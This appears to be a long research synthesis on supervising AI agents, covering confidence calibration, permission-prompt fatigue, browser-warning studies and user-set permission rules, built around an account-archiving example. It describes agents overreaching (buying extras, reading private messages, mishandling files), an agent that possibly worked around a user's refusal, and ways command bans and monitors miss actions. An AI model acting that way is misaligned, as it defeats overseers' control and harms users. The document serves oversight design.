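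*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) makes the same point about shopping agents. An agent that reports low confidence because many products look alike should proceed carefully, but one that does so because the user asked for a shirt without giving a colour or size should ask. Matsnev had five models report two scores, one for the action and one for how much the request left open, and told them to ask when the second score reached 0.5. Most recognised unclear requests better than they did with a single score, but GPT-5.1 still asked about only 48% of the unclear household tasks and 11% of the unclear shopping requests.

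Software can also work out where a doubt comes from. In the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, a model proposes several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the agent's next action under each. The total then splits into two parts:

**total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + uncertainty left within each**

Suppose the agent rates archiving Harbour Dental and leaving it alone as equally likely to be right, which is one bit of uncertainty. Archiving is certainly right if "inactive" means no logins and certainly wrong if it means no use at all. All of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which meaning the employee intended, so the agent should ask. In another case, the meaning is clear but the payment record hasn't loaded, so the two actions are equally likely to be right under every interpretation. The uncertainty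 is still one bit, but the agent should look up the record instead.

In simulated retail and airline service tasks, the missing information was in the company's systems and rules 89.1% of the time and with the user 10.9%. An agent that asked a question whenever it was unsure would mostly be asking people for things it could look up, though the split might differ at a company with messier records.

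Models also misjudge why they are unsure. According to *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), they tend to attribute their uncertainty to an ambiguous question and seldom to their own lack of ability. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) checks whether a clarification makes the model's uncertainty drop sharply. If it does, ambiguity was probably the cause, and if it doesn't, rewording the request is unlikely to help.

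### What a confidence figure means

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. If an agent marks 100 actions 90% sure and 75 of them are right, the figure is 15 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of actions with similar stated confidence:

**expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all actions × |stated confidence − share right|)**

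For those 100 actions alone, the error is 1 × |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15. If the agent also marks 300 actions 70% sure and 210 are right, the second group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the overall error falls to 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04. The overall error is low even though the agent is overconfident about the actions marked 90%, which the employee is most likely to skip checking.

Good calibration doesn't necessarily help users find the errors. An agent that marks every action 75% sure and is right 75% of the time has a calibration error of zero, yet users can't tell from those figures which quarter of the actions are wrong. Researchers use a separate measure, the AUC (area under the curve), for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no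 better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of language models between about 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

### How step confidence adds up

Small doubts about individual steps add up over a task. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A trace with "98%" beside every step would look reassuring, even though the task has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

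Steps are rarely independent, so the chance that the whole task is right could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. If all 20 steps rest on the same definition of "inactive", they may be right or wrong together, and the chance could be as high as 98%. If no two errors ever occurred in the same run, it would be 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 60%. Multiplying the figures is exact only when each one is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. An agent can also notice and repair a mistake, so a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong result.

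A score that combines an agent's confidence in each step can look informative when it isn't. Matsnev combined GPT-5.1's step confidences into a product-based score, which separated successful household tasks from failed ones very well (AUC 0.90 to 0.96). But replacing the confidences with random numbers gave an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, and the number of steps alone did better than either. Failed runs were longer, and the score mostly reflected that difference.

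### How people respond to stated doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so whether an answer was hedged did not indicate whether it was wrong.

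| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. Since they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, they probably helped by making people more careful in general. But people still weren't careful enough. When a wrong answer came with a first-person hedge, 52% of people got the question right, compared with 65% of people who answered the same questions without the AI.

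Half the answers were wrong, so almost any extra caution would have helped. If an agent is wrong once in 500 actions, the same caution would mostly delay or block correct actions. People who saw first-person hedges also wanted to use the system less.

The wording of the hedge affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. Readers of impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information (51.5% against 41.3%), while readers of first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). If an agent doesn't explain why it is unsure, an overseer may therefore infer the reason from how the hedge is phrased.

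*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models' explanations convey their uncertainty to readers. In its experiments, 301 people read models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the estimates of people who read ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

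Opening an explanation with "I am not sure" or "I am sure" lowered or raised people's confidence accordingly. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers did not become more accurate, though, apparently because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An overseer who can open the payment records is better able to correct a doubtful answer.

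The models in both studies are obsolete, so their error rates are no guide to current agents. Newer work also finds that people respond to stated doubt, but Kim and colleagues' gain in accuracy has been hard to repeat. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions and showed the AI's uncertainty for single words, for each reasoning step, for the whole answer or not at all. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66%, with no significant differences between versions. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step reduced the share of questions on which people opened a source link from 56% to 32%, perhaps because looking at the diagram of steps already felt like checking. The versions also differed in visual design, which may explain some of these effects.

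Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people one chatbot conversation each, with various confidence labels, percentages and sources. These slightly changed people's opinion of the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That fits an earlier experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), in which the accuracy people had observed influenced them more than a model's stated confidence.

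These experiments are good evidence that wording and layout change people's behaviour. Because no one in them was supervising an agent as it worked, they are weak evidence about how many of an agent's errors a particular display would expose.

### How well agents judge long tasks

Estimating confidence is harder for agents than for chatbots because agents must judge work they haven't finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five openly available models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The calibration error was 0.46 at that point and still 0.34 at the end.

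The ranking of runs improved far more than the confidence figures themselves. Stated confidence had an AUC of only about 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end. Early figures often described a line of search that the agent later dropped for another. On command-line tasks, where changes persist and agents switch approach less often, the halfway AUC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

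For research tasks, the study recommends waiting for the final confidence figure and restarting if it is low, which worked better than stepping in midway. This is reasonable when the agent has only been reading, but in the customer-accounts job the final figure would arrive after the emails had gone out.

More capable closed models have had the same weakness. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Training can reduce the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for confidence that matched the final outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Its confidence figures might therefore help a company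 decide which jobs to delegate, but they would be less useful to an employee trying to tell whether a particular run has gone wrong.

### Choosing words, numbers or marks

Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see the AI's confidence as a percentage because it seemed exact, but the interviewees disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked.

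Models also seem to be worse at expressing uncertainty in numbers than in words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 80% of cases when it used a number and in 14% when it used words.

When an agent expresses uncertainty in words, small changes in phrasing can affect how much people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between either of them and "not sure" is too large for that. Marks such as a tick, a question mark or a cross are the quickest to scan, but they can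 also change how confident a reader feels.

A designer can avoid much of this by having the agent say why it is unsure instead of how unsure it is. "Billing shows a payment last week, but sales lists this customer as closed" gives the employee something to check, unlike "62% confident". Where a number would help, it should come from past results, such as "188 of the last 200 address matches were right". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether people judge how much to trust an agent better from measured figures like this than from the agent's own statements, so the advice is plausible but unproven.

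The interface should also show each uncertainty beside the thing it concerns. A conflict between two records for a customer belongs in that customer's row, and an assumption belongs in the plan. A confidence score for the whole result is most useful at the end, when it is most likely to distinguish good runs from bad ones. Scores for individual steps are better left in the trace or used by software to decide when to look something up.

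In Matsnev's tests, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the models had to report and remember more uncertainty, apparently because describing it took effort away from the task. The drop is small, but it is a reason to have agents report uncertainty at important decisions rather than at every step.

### When a doubt should become a question

The usual objection to showing uncertainty is that people ignore warnings that appear on everything, and figures from long tasks make this hard to dismiss. If the research agents in *Last Step Matters* had raised a warning whenever confidence was below 90% at the halfway point, they would have caught 96% of the failures but flagged roughly nine runs in ten. A stricter filter discards good work instead. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives an example in which cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding over half of its valid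 answers.

An interface should show the agent's doubt only where it could change the employee's decision. An agent may be unsure whether a customer's name is "Lund Printing" or "Lund Printing Ltd", but if both names lead to the same account, the employee doesn't need a warning, and the agent can record the doubt in the trace. If the agent is unsure whether a customer has paid, it should check the billing system.

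An agent should ask a person about a doubt when the person has the answer, the answer would change what the agent does, and the expected loss from a wrong action outweighs the burden of asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar test, under which an agent asks only if the answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next action. Whether automatic connections count as use is clearly worth asking, because the answer affects forty paying customers. When billing and sales disagree about a customer, the agent can leave the account alone and list it for later, because archiving can wait.

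This filter only works on doubts the agent has. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent that was told to "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details". The sender was missing and several emails might have fit, but the agent carried on without asking. In the customer-accounts job, an agent that never thought of automatic connections would report no doubt about the forty customers, so a display of its uncertainty would leave them out.

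A separate model can look for choices the agent made but didn't mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tested eight models as monitors on 100 real coding sessions, many cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The best score for identifying the decision that needed checking was 0.52 out of 1. Such a monitor would help, but it would miss too much to replace the assumptions and totals in the plan. The employee should see those even when the agent reports that it is sure.

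## Permission prompts and why approval becomes a habit

Totals and assumptions protect the forty paying customers only if the employee reads them before clicking. Someone who has approved sixty harmless requests in a morning may approve the next one without reading it, even if it is well worded. Researchers studied this problem in confirmation boxes and browser warnings long before AI agents existed.

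### How a repeated question becomes automatic

In *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues define interface habits as "fast, automatic responses to stable interface cues". A permission prompt is close to an ideal cue because the same box appears in the same place with the same button, and pressing that button is nearly always right.

Jef Raskin observed that people answer "yes" so regularly when a box asks whether they really want to delete a file that the answer becomes part of the act of deleting. Aza Raskin wrote in A List Apart that people learn to close a document and click "OK" as one continuous gesture, so they click before thinking about the question. He expected louder warnings to make this worse, because people want to dismiss them sooner. Van Rossum (2005), in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?*, agreed that many confirmations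 are annoying but thought Jef Raskin tended to take the argument to extremes.

Habituation is a related problem, in which people pay less attention to a signal because it keeps recurring without consequence. The decline seems to begin after two or three exposures, according to a 2020 review cited in Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), a company blog post and so a weak source.

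People can also stop reading permission prompts for a good reason. If the last 300 requests were all harmless, the next one probably is too, and reading it takes time. This looks like habit to an observer, but it needs a different remedy. A new layout may interrupt a habit, but someone who has correctly learned that the prompts are nearly always harmless will start reading again only if more of them matter.

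### What browser warnings showed

The largest body of field data concerns SSL warnings, the full-page messages a browser shows when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings. They clicked through between 7.2% and 33% of the other five types of warning, which included alerts about malicious software and fraudulent sites.

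So people didn't ignore every kind of warning. Nearly all the alerts about malicious and fraudulent sites were genuine, whereas a badly configured server could trigger an SSL warning when nobody was attacking. The most common error accounted for 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings. Users clicked through these warnings most often (81.8% of the time) and fastest, getting past about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for another 17.6%. Users clicked through 57.4% of these warnings and took 2.7 seconds to get past half of them. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so might surprise, since an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work.

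Chrome's high click-through rate may also be partly due to how often it showed the warning. Firefox could save a user's decision about a site, but Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. With the decision saved, that person would click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%), but nine of ten in Chrome (90%).

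The 70.2% is now history, because Google redesigned the warning in 2014. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, removed the technical terms, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the way through behind a link marked "Advanced". They then tested the new text and the new layout on users of pre-release versions of Chrome:

| Version | Warnings that users heeded |
|---|---|
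| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% |
| New text, new layout, grey background | 58.3% |

After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Nearly all the gain came from the layout, and the plainer text added only 1.2 percentage points. People still didn't understand the danger. When they were asked to choose between two possible results of ignoring the warning, 49.2% picked the right one, which is no better than guessing.

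This success may not carry over to agents. Most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, so they had little chance to form a habit, whereas someone supervising an agent may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Google also wanted users to turn back every time, but an overseer should approve most requests, so a layout that pushes people towards refusing would mainly block correct work.

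### What Anthropic measured

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93% and called users' loss of attention "approval fatigue".

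Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule allowing any command. Another 43% had rules allowing any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. About 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

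Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

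Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated review, a model that checks each action before it runs, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The reported overlaps give the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated review allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated review's rate did not change with session length.

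### What survives scrutiny

An approval rate of 97% is, by itself, almost useless for judging an overseer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous, and two overseers each refuse 30. One refuses both dangerous requests and 28 harmless but unwanted ones. The other approves both dangerous requests and refuses 30 harmless ones.

People reject plans more often than permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains many decisions. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions and users objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans without being any more careful. People also often reject a plan just to get a better version. A high rejection rate doesn't show that people reject the right plans, either. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted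 flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

The experiment is much better evidence, because refusal was the right answer for every tester. Its main weakness is that the testers risked nothing of their own. Akhawe and Felt found the same problem in laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 36% of the people using their own bank passwords ignored a warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were role-playing with fake passwords.

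Developers protecting their own projects would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But even if they caught three times as many, or 41%, they would still miss most of them.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the researchers chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the dangerous prompt late may have been less careful from the start.

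The 17% detection rate near the start is more troubling than the later drop. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands before the session could have worn them down. Some may have brought the habit from earlier work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what it did. So showing fewer prompts might, at best, keep detection near 17% in a setting like this one. To do much better, a designer would have to change what overseers see or give them more reason to care.

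Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. It commissioned the study and compared its software with the way people typically click through prompts, not with careful review. It has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, and reports that business users of automated review ship about 25% more code changes. Its earlier post was more cautious, calling automated review "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

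Anthropic also offers evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The comparison avoids the artificial setting, but it covers only flagged sessions, users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm.

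Even allowing for these objections, the 13.6% doesn't look like the result of attentive review. It is good evidence that people with little at stake, facing a stream of ordinary prompts, will approve most of the dangerous ones. But it is a poor guide to what an overseer would catch in a real office with a better prompt. It also doesn't show how many harmless commands the same people would refuse, and later tests of any interface need to measure that too.

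### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents at work how they handle permission requests. Their October study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

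Most people rely on a few quick checks. They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). Nearly everyone (98.1%) is more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% are more willing to grant access when the agent works in an isolated environment. Two-thirds are less willing if the request doesn't fit the task.

These checks are sensible, but the mistake in the customer-accounts job would pass most of them. The employee asked for the archiving and expects it, and the company can reverse it. The only reason to refuse the command is forty of the names on the list, and none of the quick checks involves reading it.

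The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning (the explanation it displays as it works) because of time, fatigue or too much information. These causes overlap with the reasons people approve permission prompts without reading them, though the figure doesn't measure how often that happens. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another felt that following the reasoning too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. A better prompt can reduce the amount of reading, but not the time pressure people work under.

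The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true share who approve by default may well be higher. Salerno and colleagues also cite Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which observed behaviour directly. In that experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

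### Fewer prompts

If designers don't reduce the number of prompts, users will often do it themselves, and less selectively. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by using a "YOLO mode" that removes every prompt. These users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

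A designer can remove many prompts by making actions reversible and grouping related changes. Standing rules and automated review can handle others. This saves attention and makes the remaining prompts more worth reading. If one request in 500 is dangerous and software safely settles 495 of the harmless ones, the overseer sees five requests, one of which is dangerous. Approving is then wrong 20% of the time, which soon gives the overseer a reason to stop approving by habit.

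Some of the evidence that approval becomes a habit comes from studies of AI agents, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. But none of these studies randomly assigned overseers to see many or few prompts, so how much seeing fewer helps is still unknown.

### Consequences in plain words

According to Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as before-and-after comparisons, appear mostly for file edits. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 file incidents. One was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

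For the emails in the customer-accounts job, a prompt could contain the following:

| Part of the prompt | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| What will happen | 1,200 customers will receive an email saying that their account is closed |
| What is unusual | 40 of them paid last month |
| How it relates to the request | You asked for notices to the owners of inactive accounts |
| Whether anyone can undo it | No |
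| Possible answers | Leave out the 40 and send 1,160; send all 1,200; send none |

The important facts have to be in the prompt itself. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Chrome stated the type of error in the warning's main text, and click-through rates differed by 24.4 percentage points between types. Firefox left the details for a second box, and the type of error made little difference to how many people went ahead.

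The program should describe the action without recommending an answer, as Yan's prompts did. A line such as "This is safe to approve" gives the overseer a reason not to read the rest. Salerno and colleagues also suggest stating whether and how someone can reverse the action, because practitioners already consider this when they decide.

This advice is mostly an inference. Plainer wording in Chrome's warnings barely changed what people did, so a designer shouldn't expect much from replacing a command with a friendly sentence. But a prompt for an agent can be far more specific. The browser usually couldn't distinguish an attack from a badly configured server, whereas a program can count the paying customers on a list. Designers would have to test whether that specificity raises the detection rate.

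### A different form for rare and serious requests

If a request to email 1,200 people looks just like a request to open a file, the employee will approve both out of habit. A serious request should look different and have its buttons in a different place. The button labels should state what each button does, and pressing Enter should not approve the request.

The Chrome redesign is the best evidence that form matters, but it involved warnings that people rarely saw, so the special form has to stay rare as well. If it appears twenty times a day, it becomes another stable cue, and the employee will learn to click through it. Making it more alarming won't necessarily help, since Chrome's yellow version did worse than the grey one.

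Researchers disagree about whether extra clicks help. Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of Firefox users who had made the first two clicks past an SSL warning also made the third, which suggests that people decide once and then keep clicking. Felt and colleagues later put the benefit of such steps at 2% to 15%, depending on their complexity. An extra step is more likely to be worth adding if it involves the decision itself, such as choosing whether the forty paying customers stay on the list. Typing "CONFIRM" has the same flaw as typing a character's name in Guild Wars. None of this has direct support from tests with agents.

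### Answers beyond yes and no

When a prompt offers only "Allow" and "Deny", an overseer who wants to make a small change has to approve something wrong or stop the work. Many products add a third option, "don't ask again", which solves the overseer's immediate problem by removing future prompts. The overseer should also be able to allow part of an action, change it, or ask to see more before deciding.

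"Deny" can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or worked around the refusal. The researchers recommend letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. For example, forbidding an agent to read a password file is narrower than forbidding anything that requires the password.

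In the customer-accounts job, the employee might refuse to let the agent use the mail service. If the only way to refuse is a "Deny" button, the agent may send the same notices through the billing system. The interface could instead offer two buttons, "Don't use this mail service" and "Don't contact these customers". Choosing the second should create a limit that a program enforces across every tool.

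Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learns from such approvals could grant a permanent permission based on a few clicks someone made while tired. "Allow once" should therefore be the default, and an employee who wants a broader permission should choose it separately and see what it covers.

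Researchers have begun to try agent permission prompts that let people answer with more than approve or deny. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared such a system with a baseline, but its 16 participants were too few to show how often an overseer would catch a rare dangerous request. The distinction between rejecting an action and rejecting an approach comes from interviews, and Salerno and colleagues did not build or test it.

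## Rules set in advance and automated review

The employee is more likely to read a prompt about 1,200 emails if sixty harmless requests haven't come first. Rules that people set in advance can settle those sixty requests, or a second model can judge each action when it comes up. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. The commercial agents often left users to choose between answering constant prompts and handing the decisions to a model they could barely see or control.

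### Allow, ask and never

A standing rule can be set to "allow", "ask" or "never". Only "allow" and "never" settle the matter in advance, because "ask" brings up a permission prompt each time.

Rules can overlap, so the software needs an order of priority. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a ban overrides a rule to ask, and a rule to ask overrides a permission, even if the overridden rule is more specific. If the employee forbids emails to customers and then allows emails to Harbour Dental, the agent still can't email Harbour Dental. This order is cautious, but it will confuse anyone who meant the permission as an exception, so the interface should show which rule blocked an action.

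A program enforces these rules, whereas a limit typed into the conversation can be lost when the conversation is compacted, as Summer Yue's was. Anthropic warns that this can happen even with Claude Code's automated review, which treats a sentence like "wait until I review" as a reason to block an action but has to find that sentence in the conversation at every check. An interface could turn such sentences into rules. When the employee types "don't email anyone yet", it could show a button labeled "Block all emails until I lift this".

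People also need to be able to revoke permissions. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly allowed this. Commercial agents generally did better, but in early June 2026 Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke a session's access to a folder.

### Rules over tools and rules over consequences

Most permission systems attach rules to tools, such as a mail service or a particular command. A program can check these rules easily, but people find them hard to choose, because the same mail service can send a draft to a colleague or closure notices to 1,200 customers. Banning the mail service also leaves the agent able to send the notices with another tool, such as the billing system. Claude Code checks rules about commands against the text of a command, not what the command does, so a ban can miss the same operation written another way.

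A rule can instead cover a consequence, such as spending money, sending information or deleting something, whichever tool the agent uses. An employee can then forbid emails to customers without knowing that the billing system can send them. But the software needs information about which tools have which consequences.

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a program in which a model sorts tools into such categories by their names and descriptions. Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and unnecessarily stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

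Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so errors would probably be rarer in an ordinary collection. The customer-accounts job has only four tools, which a person could label in a few minutes. A company needs a model to label tools only if its agents keep discovering new ones.

### What people did with their own rules

Yan also tested whether rules over consequences protect people better than the alternatives. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

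One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining participants first set one rule for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
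| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules people set themselves blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring people to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions.

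The rules rarely made a wrong decision because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one.

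The automated review also flagged all seven overreaching actions for the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If it had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the airport ride.

It is unclear why people approved more after setting rules. Part of the difference arises because those most opposed to an action could ban it and never see the prompt. But even if the 31 automatic blocks count as refusals, the approval rate is 58%, well above the 40% among people who were asked about every action. Some may have felt that setting rules was precaution enough, though the study can't show this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

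One could also dispute what counts as overreach. One request was to call the airport and confirm the flight. Everyone in the own-rules group who got this request approved it, and many travellers would welcome such a call. Without that action, the approval rates are 61% for people with their own rules and 32% for people who were asked to approve each action, so the pattern doesn't depend on it.

The day was scripted, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan had fixed in advance which category each action belonged to and which actions the automated review would pass on, so the experiment did not test for errors in live categorization or review. Participants also had only four broad categories, though someone might reasonably want to allow a $35 ride but not a $25 lounge pass.

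The assignment to groups was also not fully random. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the own-rules group later and placed them there directly. Among the original participants alone, the gap between setting rules and approving every action was 25 points, so the late recruits don't explain it, but only 16 people in that comparison had set rules.

Choosing "ask" as a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never" only postpones the decision until the person is busier. Yan suggests telling people this before they choose, with example prompts and an estimate of how many they would get. People might also find it easier to commit to narrower rules, such as allowing payments under $50 to companies they have paid before. The experiment didn't test either idea.

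### Why people refused more than Anthropic's testers did

People who had to approve each action in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6% of the overreach, whereas Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. No study has compared the two settings directly, so any explanation of the difference is an interpretation.

Session length probably explains little of the difference. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, while some of the testers saw more than 50 prompts, but the testers caught only about 17% even early on.

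The prompts were worded very differently. Almost anyone can judge "Read your recent bank transactions", while judging a command takes technical knowledge. But the wording may have mattered less than the participants' task, since plain wording alone had little effect in Chrome's warnings. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and they spent about eight seconds on each decision. The testers were trying to finish coding tasks, and the prompts interrupted them.

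Bad requests were also common in Yan's study. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so approving everything would have been wrong 39% of the time. Each tester, by contrast, saw one planted command among ordinary prompts. Just before starting, Yan's participants had also answered questions about whether an assistant should do things like post a public update nobody had asked for, so they had a good idea of what to look for.

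A designer can copy the plain wording but not the other conditions, because a real overseer has other work to do and rarely sees a bad request. The 59.6% of bad requests that people caught is therefore better read as a result under favourable conditions than as a forecast for an office.

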